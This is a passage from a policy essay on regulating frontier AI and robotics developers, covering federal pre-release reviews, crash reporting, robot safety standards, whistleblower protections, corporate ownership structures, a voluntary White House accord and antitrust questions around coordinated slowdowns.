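Companies have already influenced existing federal rules. A draft executive order in May 2026 gave the government 90 days to examine powerful new models before release. President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, and the version he signed in June allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That same month, the administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The government can therefore already stop a product, but it has no published standard that companies could use to know in advance which products it will stop. Without one, they have little reason to invest in compliance.

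Even companies that ask for regulation may want a mild version. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Six weeks later, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, proposed tougher measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they included letting the government block unsafe models and possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or Amodei may have wanted more than the company's lobbyists thought they could get.

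### Crash reports and robot standards

Makers of self-driving cars have had to report on themselves for longer than AI companies have. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered them to report crashes that occurred while their software was driving or just after. Cruise filed a false report under this order about the woman its taxi had dragged. Leaving out the dragging might otherwise have been merely misleading, but because of the order, Cruise faced a criminal charge.

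Nobody can say whether the order made the cars safer, because there is no comparable national record from before 2021. The order also covers only crashes. Austin's school district learned from cameras on its buses that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses, though they hit no one. A company that has to report every collision but not every near miss has more reason to prevent collisions than near misses, even though a near miss is often the better warning.

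Robot makers mostly follow technical standards. The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, had a major revision in 2025. It isn't law in the United States, where the workplace safety regulator has no specific rule for robots, but factories often require it in their contracts. A maker that ignores it loses sales, so makers have a financial reason to follow it even without a regulator enforcing it.

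Humanoid robots don't fit these standards well. An emergency stop cuts the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor and the arm stays where it is, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. ISO has begun work on a separate standard for robots that have to balance to stay upright. Until customers can demand a certificate, anyone reading a maker's safety plan has to take it on trust. Robert Gruendel alleges that Figure AI weakened its plan after the investors who had seen it had paid.

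In the EU, safety certificates are a condition of sale. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. A company that skips the assessment can't legally sell the machine, which would cost it much more than most fines. Manufacturers may argue that software they freeze before sale no longer changes its behaviour and so doesn't need the assessment. If regulators accept that, many robots trained with machine learning could avoid the strictest check.

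### Protecting staff who report risks

Employees often know about a danger long before an inspector could find it. If their reports raised the chance of catching a hasty firm from 20% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter it in the two-firm race would fall from 131 to 52.4.

The best evidence on rewarding whistleblowers comes from fraud cases. In a 2010 Journal of Finance paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare and 14% in other industries. In healthcare, the government is a major customer and the law lets whistleblowers claim a share of the money it recovers. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Rewards therefore seem to prompt employees to report fraud when a promise of protection alone would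 not.

California's AI law protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer in another team may not qualify. It is also unclear whether the law covers conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR. One of OpenAI's complaints against Tomek Korbak was about such a conversation. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the federal draft from which the FRONTIER Act came also had whistleblower provisions.

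Protection for whistleblowers usually comes after they have lost their jobs. Devin Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, and he sued the following June. Companies can nearly always cite poor performance or a breach of policy as the reason for a firing, and sometimes they are right. Rewards would encourage more people to speak up despite the risk, but they would also attract weak claims, and there is no recovered money to share when an AI hazard hasn't yet hurt anyone.

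### Ownership

Another approach is public benefit corporation status, which Anthropic has. It protects directors who choose caution from shareholders who would prefer higher profits. But it does little to make reluctant directors cautious, because only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the company's public purpose under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies.

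Benefit corporation status is also easy to give up. Elon Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, but it had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The verdict is weak evidence about whether OpenAI kept to its mission, since a plaintiff can lose for lacking standing or suing too late. It does suggest that a lawsuit by a former donor who now runs a competitor is a poor way to enforce a company's mission.

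Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a body that is supposed to put the mission first. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees own no shares. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owned about 26% of the business after a restructuring in October 2025 and appoints the company's directors. The foundation also oversees the committee that can halt a release.

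No public record shows either body stopping a product. Amodei presented the delays to Mythos and to Anthropic's next model as the company's own decisions, and OpenAI attributed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to its internal tests. A trust may have no record of stopping a product because it chose cautious directors and never had to overrule them, or because it has no real influence.

The clearest test came in November 2023, before the restructuring, when OpenAI's non-profit board used its full legal authority to fire Sam Altman. Within days, nearly all the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back as chief executive while most of the board had left. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The episode shows that directors can't easily use their power if the people and computers a company depends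 on can move elsewhere. It doesn't show what would happen if directors blocked a launch for a clear safety reason, because the board gave little explanation for its decision. Anthropic's trust may now face similar pressure from the stock market, because shareholders who dislike its decisions can sell.

### Limits on speed

A careful owner still loses customers to a careless rival, so some proposals would slow all the companies together. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promise to make sure their models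 don't hack into systems, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

The accord has no penalties, sets no limit on pace, and doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan calculates that even if the audits made safety research more productive, racing labs would respond by speeding up, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. That would make the audits compulsory but still leave the pace up to each company.

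Companies that agreed on a pace among themselves might break competition law. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as only partial. An antitrust lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is an allegation, and companies can publicly support a slower pace without agreeing with each other to adopt one.

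Much of the argument about an antitrust exemption confuses sharing safety warnings with coordinating development. Companies can probably already warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that firms could exchange technical information about cyberattacks, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has said that the company needs no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and asked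 for views on a replacement in February 2026.

Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law aren't making a deal with one another. An exemption would let the companies choose how slow to go and what to call safety, while a law would leave those decisions to people who don't profit from them but would know less about the technology.

Critics say that either route would protect the companies already in the lead. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". President Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the leaders who were asking for it. Which of them is right depends on the rule. A limit on the speed of development would burden the fastest companies most, while a yearly audit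 can hurt small rivals unless the law exempts them, as the federal draft did for developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

Keeping rivals out could even slow the race. In Gan's model, each lab spends 11% of its computing power on making its AI more capable when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and as much as the model allows when there are four or five. But customers would face higher prices and less choice, and a few very powerful companies would be harder to regulate. Limiting the number of labs is therefore a poor substitute for limiting how fast they develop AI.

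Foreign competitors are a more serious problem, because an American law wouldn't bind them. In the two-firm race, a rule that binds only one firm cuts its expected payoff from 45 to 18.8 and raises its rival's to 75.2. The risk of disaster still falls from 10% to 6%, which does everyone else some good, but the firm bound by the rule will oppose it.

The size of the loss depends on how quickly the rival can catch up, so some supporters of a slower pace also want tighter controls on chips. A Chinese lab short of computing power gains less from an American delay. But the controls have been loose. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Congress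 was considering a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced ones. Nvidia, which signed the accord, makes its money selling those chips.
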